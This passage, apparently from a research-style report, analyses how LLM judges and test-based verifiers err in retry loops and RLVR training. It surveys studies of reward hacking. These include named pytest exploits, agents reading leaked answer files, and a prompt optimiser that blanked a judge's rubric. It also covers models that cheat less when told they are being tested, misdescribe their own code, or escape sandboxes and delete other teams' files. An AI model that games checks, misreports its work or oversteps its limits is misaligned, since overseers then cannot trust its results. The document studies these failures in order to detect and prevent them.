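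Checking only that a judge repeats its verdicts would miss the second kind of error. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) evaluated 21 judges with about 541,000 judgments. Two judges already in commercial use had a test–retest reliability above 0.95 but a severe position bias (they favoured a candidate because of where it appeared in the prompt). In a loop that compares each revision with the previous version, such a judge could keep choosing the revision just because it always comes second. All 21 judges showed very little preference for long answers, one of the weaknesses that Dev and colleagues list, though the study used only one rubric.

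### Remedies for noise and for blind spots

The simplest defence against a noisy judge is to store its verdict on each text and reuse it if the agent submits the same text again. An agent can get around this by changing a comma, so the loop also needs a limit on submissions or a more reliable verdict.

A judge can reject more wrong explanations with few extra readings if it reads a candidate a second time only when the first reading passes it. In the example, a wrong explanation then passes each submission with probability 0.01, and the chance that it passes at least once in ten submissions falls from 65% to just under 10%. Wrong submissions need only 1.1 readings on average. A correct explanation passes both readings 81% of the time, and if the agent resubmits it after each rejection, it passes within three submissions 99% of the time. Taking the majority of five readings lowers the chance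 that a wrong explanation passes in ten submissions to 8%, but usually requires many more readings.

More readings help only if their errors are independent, which they were not in Iyengar's test on competition mathematics. If the judge has a blind spot, the loop needs a different source of evidence, such as a person, a judge from another model family or a script that tests the point in question. The teacher's loop could require every explanation to include answers for 1900, 2000 and 2100, and compare them with a calendar. This would catch the missing century rule however well the agent had written the rest, but it would not show whether a child could follow the text. To counter position bias, the loop can show the judge each pair of versions in both orders and keep the revision only if it wins both times.

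### When wording wins approval

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a loop that came to exploit a judge's bias without help. One model repeatedly rewrote the instructions for an agent that reviewed contracts, and a judge compared the agent's reasoning with a human reviewer's. The judge favoured explanations that used certain legal terms. The first model began instructing the agent to open every explanation with a standard preamble full of those terms, and the pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent got no better at identifying defective clauses.

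Nobody trained the model in Wahi's loop to do this; only the text of its prompt changed. Hu and colleagues, whose own study of reward hacking appears below, credit Pan and colleagues with showing in 2024 that feedback loops can induce reward hacking in context, without any change to the weights.

Held-out cases might not expose this problem, because the preamble would have the same effect on the same judge when the contracts are new. In Wahi's largest suite, prompt changes raised the pass rate by 11.1 percentage points on training cases and 10.5 on held-out ones, which Wahi treats as the study's best evidence of a general improvement. But a model judged the free-form edits in that suite, so the result shows that the gain carried over to new cases, not that a lawyer would have seen it. A loop of this kind also needs to be tested on held-out cases with a judge that was not used to improve the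 prompt.

The judge sometimes detected a feature of the code but rated it wrongly. One code library contained passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 and praised the error handling as defensive. Another program leaked memory until it crashed under load, yet the judge gave it 4 for robustness, while an expert gave it 1.

Wahi tried to correct such errors by rewriting the judge's instructions, using 54 sets of code with reference scores. Four rounds of stricter definitions, score caps and verification steps never raised exact agreement above the original 46.3%. Wahi then had the judge write its reasons before its score instead of after, and agreement rose from 42.6% to 51.9%. Wahi argues that constraints on the form of the output work better than advice about what to value. The evidence is thin, because 51.9% is 28 of the 54 cases, only three more than at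 the start, and a model calibrated to human scores supplied the reference scores for 39 of the cases.

### A reviewer for code that has passed its tests

Model judges can also look for cheating in code that a test suite has accepted. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, using three exploits of pytest, a common Python testing tool. The first ends the test process early with a success code, the second returns an object that counts as equal to anything, and the third adds a configuration file that reports failed tests as passed. The researchers counted a submission as a hack if it contained one of the exploits, passed pytest and failed a stricter evaluator that ran the same code without pytest.

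Researchers first trained small open models until these used the exploits regularly, then showed their passing code to 14 other models as examples of a teammate's work on different tasks. After seeing ten examples from a trained 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, Claude Opus 4.7 hacked the check in 84.9% of its submissions, compared with 17.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.4% for GPT-5.5.

GPT-5.5 looked less safe once it received feedback. On tasks where its first submission failed, it got the error messages and up to eight more rounds to pass. It submitted at least one hack during these rounds on 24.9% of the tasks. This figure is not directly comparable with its rate for first submissions, since it covers only tasks the model had already failed and allows several chances to hack. Still, testing only first submissions would have missed nearly all of this behaviour.

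Comments in the code made a large difference to whether other models copied an exploit. In some experiments, each agent saw the previous agent's passing code, and Hu and colleagues estimated how fast a rare exploit would spread:

R = kθ₁/u₀.

Here k is the number of examples each agent sees, θ₁ is the chance that it submits a hack after seeing exactly one, and u₀ is its chance of passing when it sees none. An exploit spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks, R was 3.40 (95% interval 1.44 to 6.34) when comments justified the exploit and below 1 when they did not. The comments also became more persuasive as the code passed from agent to agent. Such comments might also sway a reviewer that reads them, but the experiment measured only their effect on other coders.

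If a reviewer screens the code before the next agent sees it, R is multiplied by the ratio of the rate at which the reviewer accepts hacks to the rate at which it accepts other passing code. This is the same kind of ratio as α/β. With R at 3.40, the reviewer must accept hacks less than 29% as often as it accepts other passing code to stop the exploit from spreading.

Hu and colleagues tested language models as reviewers in a loop where a trained model planned the solution and 13 other models wrote the code. When used only as a final gate, the reviewers blocked most hacks. But most accepted more hacks when the prompt included the code's passing test result, so a loop should leave that result out. When the loop also sent the reviewer's rejections back as feedback, every reviewer reduced the share of tasks that ended in a hack, some to about zero. Even the best reviewers rejected some genuine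 solutions.

Asking the coder to review its own work reduced hacking for every model tested, but most still produced some hacks. Self-review may fall short because a model can misdescribe its own exploits. One small model correctly identified the exploits as cheating when asked about them in general, but when asked about using them itself, it sometimes described them as a way to prevent cheating. Training under a prompt that condemned reward hacking made this description more common.

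These results are encouraging for the narrow job of spotting attempts to bypass the check. A reviewer doesn't have to solve the task to recognise a command that ends the test process. A subtle error in a contract or an explanation is harder to find, because the text may contain nothing that looks out of place.

### Estimating the true success rate

If a judge's error rates are known, they can be used to correct its pass rate. Suppose the judge accepts a share q of single attempts, and an unknown share θ is correct. By the same sum as for the chance of a pass under resampling,

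q = θβ + (1 − θ)α, and therefore θ = (q − α)/(β − α).

If a judge passes 80% of all outputs (q = 0.80), 95% of correct outputs (β = 0.95) and 30% of incorrect ones (α = 0.30), the estimated share of outputs that are correct is θ = (q − α)/(β − α) = 0.50/0.65, or 77%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen.

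The correction is small in this example because the false acceptances (7% of all attempts) nearly balance the false rejections (4%). With β = 0.96 and α = 0.75, close to the limits that AICET reported, the same 80% pass rate would mean that only 24% of attempts were correct. An error of one percentage point in q would change that estimate by almost five points.

To estimate α and β, people have to label a sample of the judge's verdicts. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does this to test whether a model's failure rate is below a safety threshold. If the estimate of α = 0.30 comes from 100 wrong answers, its margin of error is about nine percentage points, which alone gives θ a range of 73% to 80%.

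Even a defect rate corrected for the judge's errors may be of little use if the judge rarely objects. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge of customer transactions that caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect present. If such a judge reports defects in 10% of conversations, the true rate could be from 29% to 56%, depending on how often it raises false alarms. If it reports none, its verdicts set no upper limit on the true rate.

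The sample also has to come from the agent being judged, because a judge's α can rise with the agent's ability, as *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* found. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that error rates measured on one agent cannot in general be applied to another. It recommends reporting a range of possible values where the labelled sample does not cover the new agent's work.

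### Why the correction fails for a retry loop

The formula applies to single attempts, but a retry loop discards rejections and stops at the first acceptance. As the retry budget grows, q approaches 1 for any agent that can eventually get something accepted. At q = 1, with the error rates from the first example, the formula would give a success rate of 0.70/0.65, or 108%.

The final pass rate also hides differences between agents. If one agent is correct on 50% of its attempts and another on 10%, both loops will have a pass rate near 100% with a large resampling budget. By the acceptance formula, 76% of the first agent's accepted answers are correct and only 26% of the second's. Bhardwaj and colleagues call the retry budget an unreported confounder, because published reliability figures usually treat a task as one attempt. Anyone who reports a loop's pass rate should therefore also report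 how many tries the loop allowed.

Applying the correction only to first attempts would give the success rate of those attempts, not of the answers the loop returns. The success rate of returned answers depends on how difficulty varies between tasks and, with refinement, on what the agent learns from rejections. *Below the Reliability Floor* (Agrahari and Joji, 2026) is about recovering the true success rate of loops with a judge.

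The most direct solution is for people to audit a random sample of accepted outputs, with extra attention to late passes. *RetryRoute* (2026) compared early and late passes in image editing, where a judge decided whether an edited picture met the request. A second judge confirmed 84% to 93% of first-try passes, but only 51% to 75% of passes that followed a failure. The retries used new random seeds and no feedback, so the models could not have learned what the first judge accepts. The drop is expected if hard requests stay in the loop longest, as in the backlog example.

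An audit can check a larger share of late passes, as long as it accounts for this in the average. Suppose a loop returns 1,000 outputs, 800 from the first try and 200 from later ones, and a reviewer checks 50 from each group. If 46 of the early ones and 30 of the late ones are correct, the overall estimate is

0.8 × 92% + 0.2 × 60% = 85.6%.

The sample's 76 correct outputs out of 100 would understate the loop's accuracy, because late passes are correct less often and make up half the sample but only a fifth of the loop's output.

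*When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (Cho and Sun, 2026) covers when a loop should stop revising and release a candidate, a decision that comes before any audit of the returned answers. Its method collects failures that received high scores and compares new scores against them. If 1% of known failures score above 9, a single score above 9 is fairly good evidence of success. But if every candidate is a failure, a loop that checks ten scores still has up to a 10% chance of seeing one above 9, even before the agent learns what the judge prefers. Cho and Sun therefore use a statistical method designed to remain valid whichever round the loop stops at.

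### Judges as advisers

Wahi concludes that a judge's verdict should be advisory and that deterministic checks should determine the outcome. In Wahi's system, PROCTOR, one model diagnoses failures, a second proposes a change to the prompt and a third judges the proposal. None of them can apply the change. Before the judge sees a proposal, a script limits the number of edits, looks for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirms that the prompt still produces output in the required format. The judge cannot overrule a rejection by the script. If the proposal passes both the script and the judge, the system applies the change and keeps it only if the pass rate on training cases does not fall.

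An earlier version shows why the format check matters. The optimising model replaced a judge's whole rubric with a placeholder, so the judge stopped returning ratings. The scoring program filled in a 3 out of 5 for each missing rating. The 3s happened to be closer to the human scores than the original judge's ratings were, so the loop selected the placeholder as an improvement.

PROCTOR also uses what Wahi calls canary cases, which no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score on a suite that includes one is a sign that the answers have leaked. The idea came from a faulty test that required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious legal violation. Agents passed all 47 cases in that suite, including the impossible one, because they had found a file with the expected answers. Without access to files, the same agent setup passed 68.1% of the cases.

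But a deterministic rule can still accept bad work if the numbers it uses are wrong. For free-form work, the pass rate in PROCTOR's last check still comes from a model judge, so the rule would have kept the preamble that raised the score from 23.1% to 80.0%. Wrong labels can cause similar errors. In one suite, a data fault marked contracts without required tax clauses as compliant, and the loop deleted the correct tax rules from the agent's prompt to match those labels.

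Gaia2 splits the checking between scripts and a model. Its verifier compares every state-changing action with a list of required actions. Scripts check the number of actions, their order and timing, and exact values such as IDs, while a model judges only flexible content such as the text of a message. On the 450 labelled runs, 99% of the runs this verifier accepted were correct, compared with 53% for the model judge alone, and it also accepted more of the correct runs. However, people first had to write the required actions for each task, and most users of a retry loop would not have such a list.

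Without such a list, an imperfect judge can still improve results. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) used judges calibrated for simulated customer-service and app tasks to decide when to retry. The judges wrongly rejected about a quarter of successful attempts and wrongly accepted 13% to 53% of failed ones. Even so, retrying and keeping the best-rated attempt raised true success by 1.0 to 4.6 percentage points. The largest gain came on telecom tasks, where the judge wrongly accepted the smallest share of failed attempts.

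## Training on the verdict, and how often today's models game checks

A retry loop doesn't change the model, so if the tests accept an incorrect leap-year function, the user gets one bad function. But developers also use a check's verdicts to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model produces many answers, a check accepts or rejects each one, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the accepted ones more likely. A false acceptance then affects later tasks, including those of users who never see the check.

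Training can also change how reliable a pass is. As the model changes, the share of correct answers among its passes on a given task can rise or fall, whereas resampling leaves that share the same however many tries the loop makes.

### How reward can rise while correctness falls

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) divides a model's answers into correct answers, wrong answers that the check accepts, and rejected answers. It assumes that the check never changes and accepts every correct answer (β = 1). Training increases the total share of accepted answers, and all accepted answers receive the same reward, whether or not they are correct.

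In their simplest example, the model has one task and three possible answers, each with an adjustable score. The score of an accepted answer rises in proportion to how often the model already gives it, so the more common accepted answer's score rises faster. Suppose we train two models using the three leap-year tests. Model A starts by writing the full Gregorian rule 20% of the time and the every-fourth-year rule 40% of the time. Model B starts with these two figures reversed. Both fail the tests the remaining 40% of the time.

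| Functions that pass the tests | Correct functions, model A | Correct functions, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (before training) | 20% | 40% |
| 79% | 23% | 57% |
| 92% | 20% | 72% |
| 98% | 14% | 84% |
| 99% | 10% | 89% |

The pass rate rises identically for both models. Model B learns the rule, while model A improves slightly and then gets worse. A third of model A's passes are correct before training, but only about a tenth are by the end.

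A real model's parameters affect many answers at once, so Moya and colleagues also derive a general condition. Let s_G be the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the probability of a correct answer fastest, in proportional terms. Let s_H and s_N be the same for accepted errors and rejected answers, and let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. At a given moment in training, q grows if and only if

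(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The first term, which can be positive or negative, measures whether changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers. The second term is never negative, and it grows with q because accepted errors contribute to the reward in proportion to their number, so errors can reinforce their own growth. In the leap-year example the first term is −1 and the second is 2q, so errors' share of the accepted answers grows whenever it is more than half.

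q can grow without the model getting worse. As model A's pass rate rises from 60% to 79%, errors make up a larger share of its passes, but it also writes slightly more correct functions. The number of correct functions falls only once the loss from the growing share of errors exceeds the gain from the higher pass rate.

Moya and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of a simple decision problem. Correctness fell throughout when errors made up half of the accepted answers at the start, rose and then fell when they made up 30%, and kept rising when they made up 10%. Two developers could therefore use the same flawed check and get opposite results, depending on how their models tended to behave beforehand.

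### Why the verdicts cannot reveal the errors

Moya and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee spotting accepted errors in the training logs if the logs contain no information about correctness beyond the verdicts. This holds even if the logs include every prompt, answer, parameter and update.

The historian's request for a leap-year function illustrates the proof. The three tests accept both the full rule and the every-fourth-year rule, whichever calendar the historian intends. If it is Gregorian, the full rule is correct and the every-fourth-year rule is an accepted error. If it is Julian, the reverse is true. If the training is run twice with the same random choices, once for each calendar, the first answer is the same in both runs, and so are the verdict, the update and every later step. The two logs are therefore identical, so any program that reads only the log must give the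 same result for both.

The same argument applies to detecting whether there are any errors. An alarm based on the log goes off equally often whether every accepted answer is correct or some are wrong, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate, and more training data from the same check does not help.

It also limits what a developer can do about the errors. An update that makes the every-fourth-year function less common improves results under one calendar and worsens them under the other. Moya and colleagues therefore prove that no adjustment based only on the verdicts can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking fewer correct answers. Their result covers the common practice of penalising a model for moving too far from its starting point, which limits how much the model changes but doesn't ensure that the change is an improvement.

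This argument doesn't require the model's parameters to change, so it also applies to a deployed retry loop whose only feedback comes from its check. A log of a thousand passes cannot by itself show how many were correct. But the proof rules out only a guarantee that holds for every possible definition of correctness. As Moya and colleagues point out, knowledge of the task can exclude some of those definitions. For example, anyone who knows that the user wants the Gregorian calendar can read the every-fourth-year function and see that it is wrong. Deployed loops also produce evidence that the proof leaves out, such as user complaints and held-out test results.

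### Adding audits

The remedy that Moya and colleagues propose is to audit some of the accepted answers and label each one correct or incorrect. They then add a correction to each training step:

u = −λP∇p_A.

Here p_A is the probability that the model produces one of the audited errors, and −∇p_A is the change to the parameters that reduces this probability fastest. P removes any part of that change that would affect how fast the pass rate grows, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Accepted answers are either correct or errors, and the correction doesn't affect how fast their total probability grows, so any probability it takes from errors goes to correct answers.

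The guarantee requires the audits to cover every accepted error the model produces, and the correction to outweigh the ordinary reward's push towards errors. If λ is too small, q can still grow. Full coverage is demanding, since a developer with a correct label for every accepted answer could use those labels as the reward. The method's practical value therefore depends on how well it works with partial audits.

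Moya and colleagues tested this with Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. The model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the check covered only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint always produced a wrong answer that passed. They first trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that passed the check and 40% answers that failed it, then ran 20 rounds of reinforcement learning.

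| Training | Accepted answers audited | Correct answers on test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLVR | None | 2.2% |
| With correction | All | 97.2% |
| With correction | A quarter, at random | 95.2% |

With ordinary training, the check accepted 99.4% of the answers, and almost all of those it accepted were wrong. In the simplest example, an equal split between correct answers and errors would have stayed equal. Here errors displaced correct answers, presumably because copying a hint is a single habit that works on every prompt, while answering correctly requires applying the rules each time.

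The experiment shows that the effect can occur in a real language model and that auditing every answer may be unnecessary. But it was designed to make the error easy to learn and easy to correct. The hint gave the model one dominant way to cheat, so a random quarter of the answers contained plenty of examples. A rare exploit is harder to find: if one in 1,000 accepted answers uses it, an audit of 500 has only a 39% chance of including at least one.

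### What models learn from a flawed reward

Moya and colleagues cite a less artificial case from a 2026 study by Helff and colleagues, in which models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples. After RLVR, the models often listed each example's label instead of stating a rule. The check accepted these lists because it tested only whether the labels were right for the examples shown. The leap-year function that answers "yes" only for 2000 and 2024 also lists answers instead of applying a rule. New examples easily expose such a list, but if the training check never uses any, training rewards the list as much as the rule.

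The effects can also spread to behaviour that no check rewarded. In a study that Anthropic published in November 2025, a model learned to exploit the checks in coding environments after training on documents that made it better at doing so. Once more than 2% of its attempts succeeded through exploits, its misalignment scores rose on all six of the study's evaluations. These scores did not rise in a second run on the same environments, where a penalty discouraged the exploits, so training on code was probably not enough to cause the change. The documents alone did not raise misalignment either.

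Weaker evidence supports the same conclusion. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, a post on an AI safety forum, found that models fine-tuned on fairly harmless exploits also became more willing to use exploits that required serious harm and evading oversight. The post calls this "some evidence" and adds that the models' awareness of being tested may have played a role.

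Training on verdicts may also teach a model to think about the reward itself. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) noticed that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, without prompting, that its present actions might be used in training and so shape future models. Their best guess is that this grew out of reward-seeking during reinforcement learning, where a model works out what will earn reward and acts on that. They base this explanation on reading transcripts, not on a training experiment. In their examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to believe that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers wanted. A model with other goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and differently afterwards.

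### A monitor that changes along with the model

Developers can base the reward partly on how the model got its answer. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes doing this for software tasks. A monitor reads the full record of each attempt, including commands, network access and edited files, and lowers the reward if the model used a known shortcut, such as searching for the original fix. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent examines recent attempts for new shortcuts and adds any recurring ones to the monitor's list.

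The team had removed later commits from the projects' histories and turned off network access where tasks did not need it. Many of the remaining shortcuts no longer seemed to help. Attempts that overfitted to visible tests made up 30% of the total and passed less often than average. But 4.3% of attempts retrieved some form of the solution, and 72.3% of those passed, compared with 60.0% of all attempts. These correlations don't establish whether the shortcuts affected the pass rates, since agents may try some shortcuts mainly on tasks they would have failed anyway.

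The following results are averages over three versions of SWE-bench:

| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed and flagged by the monitor | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed and not flagged | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

Of the passes by the model trained without the monitor, 42% involved a flagged shortcut, compared with 1% for the model trained with it. A developer who looked only at the total pass rate would still have preferred the model trained without the monitor, because its rate was almost eight percentage points higher.

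However, the monitor that penalised shortcuts during training also counted them afterwards. A model trained this way could learn to avoid only the shortcuts on the list, and the monitor would miss the others. The regular search for new shortcuts makes this less likely, but a separate reviewer would give better evidence of how many shortcuts remain. Unflagged work can also pass despite an honest mistake that the tests missed.

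The Qwen Team also found problems with the tasks. Some instructions were a few words with no context, and some tests checked behaviour that the instructions did not mention. Such tests can reject correct work, a possibility that Moya and colleagues exclude by assuming that β is 1. The team built an agent to filter out these tasks. Tasks that the model never solved were much more likely to be faulty, so a model's repeated failure on a task is some evidence that the check is faulty. Training on the remaining tasks improved results on two of the three benchmarks and made little difference on SWE-bench Verified.

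Models also learned to exploit a model judge during training. When the judge scored web pages from only their code and screenshots, the models learned to write longer and longer code, which raised their scores. The Qwen Team replaced this judge with one that scores what happens when a script clicks buttons and fills in forms in a live browser. With the new judge, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher.

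### Does every fixed check stop working?

*The Verification Horizon* concludes from these experiences that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow". It argues that every verifier is only a proxy for what people want, and that training widens the gap between the two.

Proof checkers are a counterexample. If a check accepts no wrong proofs of a given statement, training has no accepted errors to reinforce, however capable the model becomes. In the terms of Moya and colleagues, q stays at zero. The proofs of autumn 2026 came from far stronger models than those of a year earlier, but Lean's basic task was still to check that each step follows.

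The Qwen Team also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial property, such as always returning the right answer. But a verifier can avoid having to decide every case by requiring the agent to submit a proof and rejecting any program without a valid one. The theorem means that some correct programs will fail this check, so β is below 1, but α can still be 0.

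A weaker form of the claim is better supported. Lean itself needed repairs after AI systems helped people find bugs in its kernel, and a formal statement can differ from what the user meant. A fixed set of theorems also stops being useful for training once a model can prove them all, because every attempt then earns the same reward. Developers would then need new theorems, but not a new proof checker. For ordinary software, where tests cover only part of what the user wants, the hardening experiments support the Qwen Team's advice to keep improving the check as models improve.

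### How often current models cheat

Published cheating rates for 2026 models range from under 1% to over 60%, partly because the models differ and partly because the tests count different things as cheating.

In December, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It measures reward hacking as the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives results for some models that the tracker's front page does not list.

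| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan repeated each variant only five times, so small differences mean little. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

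Besides gaming a check, the test counts reaching a goal in a way that undermines it and crossing boundaries the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. A check that measured only free space would have passed, but the agent did not need to exploit the check to delete the file. The rates are therefore only a rough guide to how often a model would game the check in a retry loop.

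Even at a rate of 0.8%, 10,000 agent runs would include about 80 with cheating. Agents can also encourage each other. Faisal reports that in July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. The agents had escaped their sandbox, and they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

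The UK government's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks that required the agent to find a hidden string of characters. It counted an attempt as cheating if the agent went beyond the task's scope or broke the rules, for instance by searching the internet for the answer or attacking a system other than the target. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a report for a Chinese technology site, gives cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

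GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 60, so the difference could be chance. These counts include failed attempts. In one case, a faulty setup had made the task impossible. The model kept trying, then wrote and ran code that contacted an internet service outside the institute's systems and set off a security alert. The institute reported no harm.

Asking the models about their conduct did not reliably reveal the cheating, because most would not admit it (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Reading the models' reasoning also missed some cases. The institute cautioned that cheating does not imply that a model intends to deceive as a person would.

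A third audit, also on cybersecurity tasks, produced much higher figures. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 tasks, split evenly across three prompts. With the ordinary prompt, 37.1% of passes involved cheating. On average, models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The cheating rate for the same runs would be about 15% as a share of all runs instead of all passes.

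A retry loop returns only passes, so the share of passes that were gamed is more useful to its user than the share of all attempts that were. The share of passes also depends more on how hard the tasks are, since legitimate passes are rarer on hard ones.

Kouremetis cites two earlier audits of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, that found far less cheating, one in 0.3% of logs and the other in 3.4% of successful runs. A prompt that listed forbidden behaviour in detail and warned that cheating meant failure cut the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under at least one of the stricter prompts. Cheating also shifted from searching the web to probing the test infrastructure, so blocking or forbidding one method is not enough to show that an agent has stopped cheating.

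### Whether models behave better because they know it is a test

The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic game checks much less often in tests than many of their predecessors and competitors. If models behave well only when they recognise a test, these rates are weak evidence of how often they game checks in ordinary use.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested this in November with an environment that offers an obvious shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour.

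| Model | Cheating without the sentence | Cheating with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 cheated about a fifth as often when it was told about the test, while Fable 5.1 hardly changed. If Fable 5.2 had recognised all of Gray Swan's scenarios as tests, and recognition had the same effect there, its 4.1% rate would correspond to about 20% when it did not suspect a test. This only illustrates how much awareness could matter. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, which peralice calls very unlike normal tasks.

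The added sentence may also have worked as an instruction. Telling a model that someone is measuring its behaviour suggests that behaviour matters more than the score. A change of wording had a large effect on some models in ImpossibleBench too. But Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test even without the sentence, in which case the comparison understates the effect of awareness.

On a wider benchmark that was still in development, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. The grader's warnings about Fable 5.2 looked like errors at first, because the model's explanations described honest solutions. But the code used slightly different numbers from the explanations, and the differences changed what the solutions did. This mismatch is troubling for loops that rely on an agent's own report. peralice's tentative view is that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and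 exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5.

Anthropic's own tests also found growing evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports figures from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge then scored whether the model had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. This was true of 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema mainly objects that Anthropic says little about how awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that information, nobody can correct the published rates for awareness.

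Awareness probably does not explain all of the decline in cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 even without the added sentence (34% compared with 57%). On Gray Swan's test, the rate fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5, while the share of transcripts in which awareness shaped a choice rose by only four percentage points. Those transcripts come from different tests, so the comparison is loose. peralice also says Fable 5.2 appears to be the first model whose cheating depends on being told about a test, which makes older models' results easier to take at face value.

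The evidence therefore supports a real improvement, but its size is uncertain. Fable 5.2's lowest rates of gaming checks come from situations where the model had the strongest evidence that someone was watching. To learn how a model behaves in its own loop, a team can run a sample of its real tasks with and without a sentence about testing, and have people examine the accepted code instead of the agent's description of it.
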